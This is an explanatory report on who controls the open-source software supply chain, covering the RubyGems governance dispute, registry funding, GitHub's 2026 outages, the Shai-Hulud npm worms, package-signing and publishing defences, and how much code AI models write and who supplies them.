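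Ruby Central wanted to cut that role. In August Arko offered to do it unpaid in exchange for the registry's access logs, which a consultancy could use to work out which companies used which gems. The committee overseeing the budget objected that the logs held IP addresses and other personal data. Arko has said that he wanted only company-level information. Even at a small registry, the record of who installs what was worth roughly an engineer's part-time pay.

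On August 25 Arko announced rv, a tool that might eventually replace RubyGems and Bundler. He was building it with Samuel Giddins, Ruby Central's security engineer, who had just given notice. The next day, Haught wrote to the committee that he had already been planning to speed up Arko's removal.

What followed took ten days:

- **September 9–10.** Haught asked Hiroshi Shibata, one of the five administrators, to change the permissions. Shibata took administrator rights from Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde, and gave them to Haught.
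- **September 14–16.** Emde proposed written rules for governing the projects. Arko said he would find someone to restore his rights whether Ruby Central agreed or not. Shibata restored all three, at Ruby Central's request, and Haught kept his new rights.
- **September 17.** On a video call, four maintainers told Haught that they did not accept a Ruby Central employee holding administrator rights that the existing administrators had not granted.
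- **September 18.** Ruby Central's board decided to end Arko's and Giddins's access. Haught removed four people from the business account, thinking that this would only lower their permissions. GitHub's system dropped them from every team and project, and the only way back was a fresh invitation. One of the four was David Rodríguez, the most active contributor to Bundler, whom nobody had meant to throw out.
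- **September 18–19.** Haught apologized by email. A colleague invited Emde back, and Shibata canceled the invitation 14 minutes later. Ellen Dash, another active maintainer, lost her access too and went public, calling it a hostile takeover.

Josef Šimánek, whose rights nobody had touched, removed himself on September 23. Rodríguez turned down an invitation to return. Six contributors had now gone.

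Ruby Central's *Our Stewardship* gave the reasons for the changes. Ruby Central was responsible for a service that millions of developers use, and an access review had found many of its systems under one person's control. People who had left were no longer bound by contracts, and privacy laws required signed agreements with anyone who could see personal data. Ruby Central described the changes as a temporary hold and denied a takeover. Its *Source of Truth Update* (2025) said it did not fork the code (make an independent copy and develop that) because a copy would not have been the official source of the tools while other people could still publish the originals. This is a decent argument, because anyone may copy open-source code, but the copy does not come with the name that everyone's computer already looks for.

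Ruby Central had good reason to close the accounts of people who had left, especially with the Shai-Hulud worm spreading through npm that week, but it did so badly. At the end of September Arko discovered that he still had the highest level of access to the registry's Amazon cloud account. Ruby Central treated this as a security incident and threatened to sue him, while Arko said he had acted to protect the service. The maintainers concluded that Ruby Central was not competent to hold such access. Ruby Central concluded that one person had held too much, and both were probably right. Ruby Central's own review found no sign of harm to users' data. In March 2026 it announced that an independent audit had been inconclusive because key logs no longer existed.

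The maintainers never disputed that Ruby Central ran the registry, but they objected to it also taking RubyGems and Bundler, which they and earlier volunteers had written. Arko (2026) argues in *Four months of Ruby Central moving Ruby backward* that the projects' written policies required the existing maintainers to approve any removal, and that five of the six people affected never got an explanation. Arko also quotes a September 18 message in which Haught admitted that Ruby Central had confused owning the code with owning the servers. Brockmeier, an outside journalist, read the merger agreement with Ruby Together and found nothing in it that handed over control of the projects.

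That seems to be the stronger case on ownership. On practical control, the maintainers were asking for a lot. They wanted to decide among themselves who could have administrator rights on a GitHub account that also gave access to somebody else's registry. They did suggest on the call that Ruby Central fork the parts it needed for the service, but they could equally have offered to move their own projects out.

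### What the incident report settled

Richard Schneeman, who wrote the incident report of March 31, 2026, joined Ruby Central's open source committee a month after the events. He spent more than 20 hours on interviews and checked what people told him against GitHub's access logs. He bluntly criticizes Ruby Central for having no procedure for removing people, giving those affected no proper explanation, and avoiding plain speaking in the hope of preventing a walkout.

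Some of the evidence also weakens the maintainers' case. Evan Phoenix had held business-level rights on Ruby Central's behalf until Arko removed them in February 2025. Schneeman also writes that after the video call, Arko offered to leave quietly in return for a license to use and resell the logs.

Schneeman is an insider, though, and he doesn't say who on the board or the committee argued for what. The logs are good evidence of who changed which permission and when, but not of why they did it, which was the most bitterly disputed question.

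Citing an anonymous source, Ruby developer Joel Drapper reported that Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company that depends heavily on Ruby, had pressed Ruby Central to take control. Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central board member, then wrote that the organization had faced a deadline to tighten its controls or lose funding. Ruby Central has denied that any sponsor set a deadline, and a former Shopify engineer said two ex-colleagues had told him the company made no threat. Schneeman interviewed five people who attended an early September meeting at a Rails conference, where the pressure supposedly began, and concluded that Ruby Central would have removed Arko anyway.

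Haught's August 26 message supports that conclusion because it predates the meeting, but it doesn't explain the hurry on September 18. Dumlao's statement is also hard to reconcile with the denial. Shopify may well have said nothing improper, but an organization running out of money with one big sponsor left can guess what that sponsor would like.

### gem.coop and the handover

In early October 2025 the six who had left announced a rival server, gem.coop. Anyone can switch to it by changing one line in a project's configuration. According to its current site, gem.coop copies every gem from RubyGems.org as soon as it appears, lets authors publish under their own prefix, and is testing a service that hides new versions for 48 hours so people have time to spot malicious ones.

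Copying the gems was easier than getting authors and toolmakers to move. Until they do, gem.coop has to keep copying from RubyGems.org, so Ruby Central's decisions about what to add or remove there also affect gem.coop. The threat of leaving therefore puts some pressure on Ruby Central, but not much.

On October 17, 2025, Yukihiro Matsumoto, the creator of Ruby, announced that the Ruby core team would take over the RubyGems and Bundler repositories. Cureton's *Ruby Central Statement on RubyGems & Bundler* confirmed that Ruby Central would keep running the registry and help manage the two programs. The installer and the registry now have different owners, which makes it harder for one party to abuse both. The removed maintainers Brockmeier asked said nobody had consulted them.

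The handover did not end the quarrel, though Wintermeyer thought in *Final Word* that it had calmed the community. In July 2026 Arko wrote in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* that Ruby Central was still threatening to sue unless he gave up his claims to the Bundler name and to back pay. Ruby Central says it never started a lawsuit and has sought a settlement throughout.

### Ruby Central in 2026

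In April 2026 two board members announced that Ruby Central was in "real financial jeopardy". It had parted with its executive director, finance chief and PR agency, and the volunteer board would do much of the work itself. By Arko's count, nine of Ruby Central's ten open-source contributors and six of the registry's seven operators are gone.

Even so, the RubyGems registry kept working. Ruby Central says the registry serves tens of billions of downloads a year with almost no interruption. The organization has also written the offboarding checklist it lacked in 2025. The core team continues to develop the installers, and *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1* (Shibata, 2026) announced an option to skip any version less than seven days old. There has been no visible damage so far from losing the six maintainers, who believed they were hard to replace.

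Shopify is probably part of the explanation. Drapper reported that its employees covered the on-call shifts right after the walkout. *Rails World '26* (Tagwerker, 2026) describes a talk by a Shopify developer who is now a maintainer of RubyGems.org and helped build two of its recent features. Shopify had also promised $1 million over four years, about as much each year as Sidekiq had withdrawn. That program ended in June 2026, and Shopify then joined its successor, the Ruby Alliance, in which several firms contribute money and engineers' time.

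### Ten trillion downloads

Other registries have the same funding problem in a milder form. On September 23, 2025, the operators of PyPI, Maven Central, crates.io and Packagist, among others, published an open letter, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Harris, 2025). They complained that a few organizations pay for nearly everything while the heaviest users, mostly companies, pay nothing. Automated builds download the same files over and over because no one has set them up to keep copies. A project with 700 packages whose build service starts from scratch 50 times a day would make 35,000 downloads a day, possibly for a single developer.

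Coding agents add to the load on package registries because they install packages and run builds at any hour. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint post by the registries and several foundations, expects more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, or over a billion an hour. PyPI is gaining nearly 900 new packages a day, about two and a half times the 2025 rate. Dealing with malicious packages adds more work, and attackers use AI too. By May 2026 the registries had formed a working group on funding, hosted by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects.

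The Rust Foundation (2026) estimated that downloads were already close to 10 trillion in 2025, which would mean modest growth, though both totals are rough. Neither organization separates agents from ordinary build servers, so it is hard to say how much of the load comes from agents.

OpenSSF says the registries' bandwidth, servers and staff cost millions of dollars a year. Even if the total were $50 million, 10 trillion downloads would cost half a cent per thousand. Any large software company could easily pay the whole sum, so each can leave it to the others. GitHub, Microsoft and Google signed neither statement, perhaps because they pay for their own registries and can cover the cost from the rest of their business.

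The signers want to turn heavy commercial users into paying customers. Ideas in the open letter include partnerships, faster or more reliable service for paying users, and extras such as usage statistics. Selling usage statistics is awkward after the Ruby dispute, because Arko says he wanted only company-level usage data. Totals compiled by a registry are much less intrusive than raw logs in a consultant's hands, but both are ways to make money from monitoring users.

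### Do the payers get a say?

Ruby Central has said that its sponsorship agreements give sponsors no authority over staff, projects or governance. In its post, OpenSSF promises to keep access open and free for individuals, and the open letter says that the aim is not to close anything.

Funders can hold power over a registry without a formal vote, because they can withdraw their money. Grants made up about 62% of Ruby Central's funding when Haught presented the figures in mid-2025. Sidekiq used this power openly when it withdrew its pledge over Hansson. Ruby Central let Hansson speak anyway, but losing the pledge left Shopify as the sponsor it could least risk upsetting.

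The Ruby Alliance offers companies more influence than the old sponsorships did, because Ruby Central promises, as a benefit of membership, that members' developers will "help shape priorities". Deciding which feature to build next is very different from deciding whose package to remove, but an administrator employed by a member company could do both.

Arko points out that two of the five board members work for Gusto and thoughtbot, the first two companies to join the Alliance, and says that nobody disclosed the conflict of interest. Both men were on the board before their employers joined, so the companies did not buy the seats, but the men still help decide how to spend their employers' money. Ruby Central's new bylaws, adopted in June 2026, limit how many representatives one company can have and set rules on conflicts of interest. Existing directors still choose new ones, so neither the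 companies that pay nor the programmers who depend on the registry can vote directors out.

With more paying customers, a registry would depend less on any one of them, which is Ruby Central's argument for the Alliance and a good one. Paid access would also make it easier for operators to watch their users and cut one off, whether or not they ever want to. At present anyone can download from these registries without identifying themselves. To charge heavy users, or to slow down those who won't pay, an operator has to know which company is behind the traffic and be able to limit it.

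## Who controls code hosting, building and signing?

Besides running npm, GitHub is the main host for source code. Its Actions service is one of the leading build services, and it sells Copilot, which suggests code and also works as a coding agent. Microsoft owns GitHub and makes the popular editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The developer of the repair shop's booking page could write it in VS Code with Copilot's help, store it on GitHub, fetch her packages from npm and build the page with Actions. She would deal only with Microsoft until the page reached the shop's server.

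This is convenient and voluntary for developers, but it also lets one operator's mistakes affect many people. GitHub made several such mistakes in 2026.

### The outages of 2026

On August 17, GitHub's website, logins, code review, Actions and Copilot all failed or slowed down at the same time. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), the outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. Traffic had reached a new peak, and one component in a data center in the central US did not scale up to handle it. The overload spread to the system that checks logins, which most of GitHub's services depend on.

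*Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights a problem described in GitHub's first write-up. During an outage at GitHub, which Microsoft owns along with Copilot and VS Code, the service that issues Copilot's login tokens slowed down, and a bug in VS Code made the editor keep retrying. Requests rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000, and engineers had to block them before the service could recover.

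Two shorter incidents show leverage more clearly. On April 23, a fault in GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved changes in order, undid changes that had already been merged. GitHub (2026) counted 658 affected repositories (projects' stored code and history) and could not repair all of them automatically. On May 26, GitHub's automated account review suspended the account that Actions runs under. GitHub (2026) reports that no new build could start for an hour and 36 minutes. It has since put such accounts on a list that exempts them from automated action.

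In April the operator altered its customers' code without their knowledge, and in May it cut off everyone who builds with Actions by suspending one account, though nobody meant harm in either case.

Actions failed twice more in August, once for more than ten hours. GitHub (2026) traced one failure to a routine update on servers that were already close to their limit, and the other to an overloaded database. GitHub listed five incidents that month, which lasted about 33 hours in total, or 4.5% of the month, though two of them affected only parts of Copilot. In *GitHub availability report*, Oleksy (2026) records two incidents in September. There were eight in October.

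### How far are coding agents to blame?

GitHub's explanation is growth, which it attributes mainly to coding agents. In October 2025 it set out to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had raised the target to thirtyfold, because agents' work had sped up sharply since December. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion in August. Completed Actions runs more than tripled between the start of the year and August.

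Press reports have mostly accepted this. Bishop (2026) wrote in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform* that AI coding tools had created more demand than GitHub had planned for. GitHub's figures don't separate agents' commits from people's, but it is hard to think what else could double commits in four months.

Growth doesn't explain all of GitHub's failures, though. The merge queue fault and the suspended account had nothing to do with load, and GitHub thought a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) had probably caused a search failure in April. Gergely asked in *The Pulse* why AI load had broken GitHub and not other vendors. He also quoted third-party trackers that put GitHub's availability at 90% one month and 86% the next. These figures probably include minor faults that GitHub leaves out; otherwise, the spring was much worse than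 August. GitHub sells a coding agent, so it has some interest in blaming the outages on the popularity of such agents, but it also wrote that the growth does not excuse them.

GitHub has been moving from its own data centers to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which carried about 58% of its load by August, up from 12% in May. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* that Microsoft had turned to Amazon, its biggest cloud rival, for extra capacity, based on two anonymous sources who spoke to Business Insider. According to Windows Central's *Rampant AI‑driven GitHub outages force Microsoft into an unlikely alliance*, Microsoft confirmed that GitHub was looking for capacity from outside providers but did not mention Amazon. Using a second cloud would protect GitHub's customers from a failure at Azure, but not from a wrong decision by GitHub.

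### The worm in npm

The outages were GitHub's own doing. The Shai-Hulud attacks came from outside, and GitHub's central position helped both the attackers and the defense.

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one victim to the next. Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through npm packages. npm lets a package run a script on any machine that installs it, and an infected package uses that script to search the machine for credentials, such as GitHub logins, keys to cloud services and npm publishing tokens, which let their holder publish new versions of packages. When the worm finds a publishing token, it publishes an infected version of every package that the token's owner can publish, and those versions infect whoever installs them. Trent (2026) points out in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that the attacker has nothing left to do after the first break-in.

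GitHub learned of the worm on September 14, 2025. Its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* describes how it removed more than 500 infected packages and stopped the worm from spreading by blocking npm uploads that contained known traces of it. Maintainers acting separately would have needed much longer, and some would never have noticed the worm. GitHub could use the same filter to block any other package, though there was little reason to worry about that during the attack.

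The Shai-Hulud worm returned in November as Shai-Hulud 2.0 and infected 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to a count by the monitoring company Datadog cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The worm posted everything it stole to public GitHub repositories, so the attackers did not need their own server to receive it. It was built to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send anything out, though it is unclear how often that happened.

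On May 11, 2026, a group known as TeamPCP released a worm variant called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread on PyPI as well as npm. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* reports more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours. The victims included TanStack, a family of popular web development tools, and the AI company Mistral. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* reports that the worm added itself to the settings of VS Code and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it would survive a restart.

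The largest wave of 2026 was ChainDrop, on August 4. StepSecurity (2026) counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions poisoned in under four hours. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* compares other counts, which range from 79 packages verified by the security firm SafeDep to at least 868 reported by its competitor Aikido. At the time, nobody could reproduce the larger totals from public lists.

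The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the affected packages at 2 billion downloads a month. Almost all of those come from keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, which together have nearly 450 million downloads a week, and most were probably of older, clean versions. The poisoned keyv was version 6.0.0, so projects set to accept only version 5 updates would not have fetched it automatically. The poisoned flat-cache was numbered 6.1.24, like a small fix, so projects set to accept any version 6 update would have taken it at the next install.

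GitHub's ability to block a known worm also has limits. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a version researchers had already documented got into four npm releases despite the registry's malware scanning. *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June Microsoft had to disable more than 70 hacked repositories after someone forgot to change exposed credentials.

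### Trusted publishing

A publishing token works from anywhere until it expires or somebody cancels it. Projects that publish automatically had to leave one where the build service could use it, so the early Shai-Hulud waves found plenty to steal. Trusted publishing removes the stored token:

1. A maintainer tells the registry, once, which repository and which workflow (a scripted series of build steps) may publish the package.
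2. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a token that expires within minutes. The token is a signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to.
3. The workflow sends the token to the registry, which checks the build service's signature and compares the details with what the maintainer entered.
4. If they match, the registry accepts the new version.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, followed by RubyGems in December 2023, crates.io and npm in July 2025, and NuGet in September 2025. After the first Shai-Hulud worm, GitHub also announced that npm would abolish its old permanent tokens and limit the remaining kind to seven days.

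The registry can now verify with fair confidence that a publishing request came from a particular workflow in a particular repository, but not whether the maintainer wanted the release or what else was running inside the workflow.

When attackers compromised TanStack's npm packages in May, the project had already switched to trusted publishing and every maintainer used two-factor login, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. SLSA (2026) explains that the attackers put their own code into the build cache, and TanStack's genuine release workflow loaded it. That code took a short-lived token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish straight to npm, skipping the conditions that the workflow placed on a release. CybelAngel writes that the attackers stole no credentials, but this leaves out the token, which lasted only a few minutes.

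InfoQ (2026) reports that several developers said afterwards that many organizations do not know GitHub Actions shares its cache between workflows. Some said trusted publishing removes the long-lived token that a thief could steal from a laptop, but makes the build machine a much better target.

### Sigstore

Ordinary signing has a similar weakness, because a maintainer has to keep a private key safe for years. Kalu and Davis cite several studies that found patchy use of signing, especially in open source. Sigstore, an open-source project, removes the need for a long-lived key. A developer or build job proves its identity with a short-lived token like the one in trusted publishing. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for a few minutes. The signing program signs the file, records the signature in a public log and deletes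 the key. Anyone can check later that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

A signature logged this way shows that someone who controlled a named account or workflow signed that exact file at a certain time. A maintainer can also search the log for signatures in her name that she never made. With an ordinary key and no log, she might never learn that someone had copied the key.

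Like any other signature, a Sigstore signature doesn't show that the code is safe or that the signer was authorized. Sigstore would also have signed SolarWinds' malicious update, and the TanStack attackers used a stolen token to get a genuine Sigstore certificate.

### SLSA levels

A signature covers a finished file, and provenance adds how the file came about. SLSA grades a build's provenance in three levels:

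- At level 1 the provenance only has to exist, and whoever built the file could have written anything in it.
- At level 2 a hosted build service has to produce and sign the record, so a developer cannot invent one on her own laptop.
- Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds apart, so that one cannot influence another, and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

With provenance, a user can check that a file came from the expected repository and build service, but not whether the code in that repository is malicious. The SLSA project says valid provenance did not protect people in the TanStack attack. The attackers published 84 malicious versions, apparently two for each of the 42 packages CybelAngel counted, and the provenance records correctly identified TanStack's repository and workflow. The attack relied on the kind of interference between builds that SLSA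 level 3 is meant to prevent.

The ChainDrop attacker needed no such trick. NopalCyber's *Shai-Hulud Resurgence* (2026) describes how the attacker took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer, put malicious code into the repository and let the project's normal workflow publish it. The release's provenance was valid, and it correctly recorded the repository and workflow that produced the package. Datadog Security Labs saw the same account push similar changes to other projects a few minutes later.

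### Staged publishing

npm's next measure was to put a person back into the process. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* announced it in May 2026. A build uploads the new version to a queue, where nobody can install it, and it stays there until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. Projects can combine this with trusted publishing and let their workflow do nothing except add to the queue. A thief who steals the workflow's token can then only put a package in front of a maintainer who isn't expecting it.

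An approval shows that someone with a maintainer's login and second factor agreed to the release, but not that they read any of it. The queue holds the finished package, which is tedious to inspect, and a maintainer who approves forty releases a month will probably soon stop looking. Staged publishing is also optional. It had been available for more than two months when ChainDrop began, but the poisoned version of keyv still went straight from the workflow to users, so the project had presumably not turned it on.

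None of the four measures covers every kind of attack, but together they cover more than any one of them does. Sigstore and SLSA share a column here, since in practice npm uses Sigstore to sign provenance:

| Attack | Trusted publishing | Signed provenance | Staged publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals an npm token (first Shai-Hulud wave) | Stops it, if the package accepts no tokens | Helps users who notice that the provenance is missing | Stops it, if every release has to go through the queue |
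| A thief takes over a build job (TanStack) | No help | No help | Holds the release until a maintainer looks |
| A thief takes over a maintainer's GitHub account (keyv) | No help | No help | Holds the release, unless the thief has the npm login too |
| An intruder alters files on the build server (SolarWinds) | No help | Little help, unless every build starts on a clean machine | No help, because the company would have approved |
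| The maintainer is the attacker (xz) | No help | Some help: the attacker has to put the hidden lines in the public source | No help, unless a second person has to approve |

### Has trust moved to a few companies?

Critics can say that these defenses replace trust in thousands of maintainers with trust in a handful of companies. When an npm package lives on GitHub and uses all four measures, GitHub stores the source, runs the build, issues the token that identifies the build and operates the registry that accepts the token. Only Sigstore's certificate authority and log are outside the company, and they rely on GitHub to identify who is making the request. Kalu and Davis count two parties a user has to trust when the author sends a file directly, three with a registry in between, and four with mirrors or company caches. Trusted publishing and Sigstore add a build service, an identity provider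 and a certificate authority, but on npm several of these parties are the same company.

Accepting releases from GitHub workflows gives Microsoft little new power over npm, because npm's staff could already replace a file or reassign a package. The change is larger at PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, which other organizations run. Once a Python project tells PyPI to accept releases from its GitHub workflow, GitHub, or anyone who gains control of its token system, could technically publish a new version of that project. There is no public evidence that GitHub has misused this ability, and a false release would leave public traces. Still, PyPI, which a charity runs, now depends partly on GitHub's honesty.

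A project that can publish only through GitHub Actions also depends on GitHub staying online, so it could not have released an urgent security fix during the worst hours of the August 6 outage. Under npm's plan, a maintainer can still publish from her own computer with two-factor login.

Maintainers still matter, though, and the critics are wrong if they mean otherwise. Maintainers decide what goes into the repository, and ChainDrop began with one maintainer's account. The defenses removed some ways to impersonate a maintainer and put a few companies in charge of verifying identities, which is probably a good trade. The attacks so far have gone through individual accounts and projects, and nobody has reported an attacker in control of GitHub's own signing system. A failure there would be far worse than any of the waves of attacks described above, and the record is too short to tell how likely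 it is.

The designers can reply that nothing in the protocols is specific to GitHub. The tokens follow OpenID Connect, an open standard that any build service can adopt. SLSA's provenance has a field that can name any builder. GitHub's September 2025 plan included accepting more providers for trusted publishing on npm. Adding providers is also fairly safe. Each can vouch only for packages whose maintainers chose it, so a dishonest one would endanger only its own customers' packages.

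The design does not itself lock users in, but their choices may still be limited in practice. A registry has to decide whose tokens to accept, and it has good reasons to reject a build service run by a single developer. It will mostly accept large providers, and developers will mostly use the one that already hosts their code. Competition might come from AI companies, some of which have started to buy build and hosting tools.

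Moving a project to another host is easier than moving a registry, because Git, the system that GitHub is built on, gives every developer a full copy of the code and its history. The programming language Zig and the terminal program Ghostty have left GitHub. But the discussions, the build workflows and the approvals at each registry do not move with the code, and every package that lists GitHub as its trusted publisher needs a new registry entry before the new host can release it.

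Whoever runs the tools also sets their defaults. npm can install a package from a Git repository instead of from the registry, and attackers can abuse that route. GitHub has announced that the next major version of npm's installer will block such installs unless the user allows them. This is a sensible precaution that most users will never notice, but everyone who keeps the default will lose one way to install packages without going through npm's registry.

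## How much code does AI write, and who supplies the models?

The supplier of a code-writing model sets far more defaults than the maker of an installer. How much power this gives the supplier depends on how much code the models write and how many companies supply them. Estimates of the AI share vary widely. Google put it at 75% of its new code in April 2026, while a February figure for several hundred other companies was 26.9%.

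### Where 75% and 26.9% come from

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced on April 22, 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025. Engineers still have to approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

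In a June 2024 research post, Google defined such a share as the number of characters engineers accept from AI suggestions, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones they type by hand. Google excluded pasted text. If the 75% follows the same definition, an engineer who types 100 characters and accepts 300 has reached it, even if she later rewrites half of the 300. An agent that writes whole files raises this ratio quickly.

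The estimate that AI wrote 26.9% of merged code from November 2025 to February 2026 comes from Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of DX, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* (2026) describes the talk in which she presented it. Merged code is code that passed review and went into a project's main version, and the figure leaves out AI code that people substantially rewrote. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) explains that the company asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. The figure is therefore based on developers' own estimates, although ShiftMag mentions data on 4.2 million developers.

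DX repeated its survey, and Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* put AI's share of code at 52.7% for April to June 2026, across more than 500 organizations. This closed a little over half of the 48-point gap with Google within a few months. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in definition, since a count of accepted characters includes code that people later rewrite. Google also builds its own models and had strong reasons to adopt them early, whereas DX's sample includes banks and retailers.

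DX's exact numbers may be unreliable. For the first quarter of 2026, its newsletter gave 27.4% and Reock's later report gave 34%. The developers surveyed may exaggerate their AI use if their managers reward it, or forget work that agents did alone. DX acknowledges both problems in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), and treats the answers as estimates of how much work people hand to AI, not of lines of code produced.

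### Surveys and traces

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers in May–July 2026 about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives averages of 47% fully written by agents, 38% written with some AI help and 27% written by hand. These add up to 112% because people chose from ranges, and scaling them to 100% puts the agents' share at about 42%. About 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than four fifths of their code, so the engineers in Nolan's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) who say they have stopped writing code are still a minority.

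The JetBrains survey also found that developers who mainly use C and C++ still write 38% of their code by hand, the most of any group. Much of the software at the bottom of the dependency tree, including xz and OpenSSH, is written in C, so agents are probably reaching the deepest dependencies last.

Another method is to look for traces that agents leave in public projects, such as configuration files and signed commits. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) found them in 22–29% of about 128,000 GitHub projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found them in at least 72% of nearly 12,800 projects created after August 2025. Among adopters, the median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30%, compared with 10% in older projects.

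Those commit shares are almost certainly too low, because users can switch off an agent's signature. Robbes and colleagues found that the median "human" commit in new projects added 29 lines, against 10 in older ones. They suspect that agents wrote many of those commits, because they don't believe that people suddenly became three times as productive. However, the sample includes only projects with at least 100 commits, which may favor projects that use agents.

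The definition of AI-written code can change the estimated share as much as a year of progress does. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions on GitHub and estimated that by December 2024, AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors. DX (2025) found a lower share, 22%, at companies a year later.

By mid-2026, it was roughly true that AI wrote most new code at companies that used the tools heavily, and this was becoming true elsewhere. It was probably not true of the code already running, most of which people wrote before AI agents existed.

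A larger AI share also matters more if people check the code less. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents raise coding productivity but that code review limits the gain, because changes take longer to review and need more revisions. In DX's data, the median change grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year. Reviewers are still checking the code, but they have more to read in each change, which makes skimming more tempting.

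### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding up the squares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The newest spending shares come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published on November 3. Menlo combined a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers with its own bottom-up estimates. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, gives its shares of what companies spend on calling language models from their own software: 55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. The index is then

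55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067.

The remaining 5% of the market can add at most 25 points. A score of 4,067 is equivalent to a market with about two and a half equal suppliers. A year earlier, the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which give a score of 2,770.

Menlo discloses that it has invested in Anthropic, and it congratulates Anthropic on its IPO at the top of the report's web page. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a rival firm, found that OpenAI led with about 56% of companies' spending on models. The Decoder noted that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Each investor's survey therefore ranked a company it had invested in first. The results could differ without any dishonesty, because a16z polled 100 executives at very large companies, at an earlier date, and both firms may know more about the customers of companies they partly own. Still, neither survey is reliable evidence of which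 company leads.

Both surveys still describe a highly concentrated market:

| Shares of what | Largest shares | Index | Producer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending on model access, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55, OpenAI 31, Google 9 | about 4,070 | Invests in Anthropic |
| The same, 2025 | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | 2,770–2,910 | The same |
| Large companies' spending on models, their forecast for 2026 (a16z) | OpenAI 53, Anthropic 18, Google 18 | 3,460–3,580 | Invests in OpenAI |
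| Coding tools that developers use at work, scaled to 100 (JetBrains) | Claude Code 35, Copilot 19, Codex 15, Cursor 11 | about 2,100 | Sells competing tools |

The last row comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey in which 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, 21% Copilot, 16% OpenAI's Codex and 12% Cursor. The scaling is crude because people use several tools, so the answers overlap. Counting tools also understates concentration among models, since Copilot and Cursor both resell models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

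Rojas reports that Claude Code and Codex received $24 billion of the $34 billion spent on coding alone, or 70%, but does not say how the two divided it. They contribute at least 2,450 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the amount if their shares were equal.

The ranking of suppliers depends heavily on the question asked. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked companies which platform they mainly build their agents on. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. These platforms run agents of all kinds, not only coding agents.

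### When suppliers cut customers off

Windsurf, a popular coding tool, sold its users access to Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. The cut followed news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at a TechCrunch event that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers.

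Both reasons make business sense, but the reduced access to Claude still left Windsurf in trouble. It bought what Claude capacity it could from other companies that host the model, and told some users to bring their own Anthropic accounts. The OpenAI deal fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Claude came back. Windsurf's users caused neither the loss of access nor its return.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that August. Wired reported that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude through its programming interface. Anthropic said this breached its terms, which forbid customers to build competing products with Claude, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

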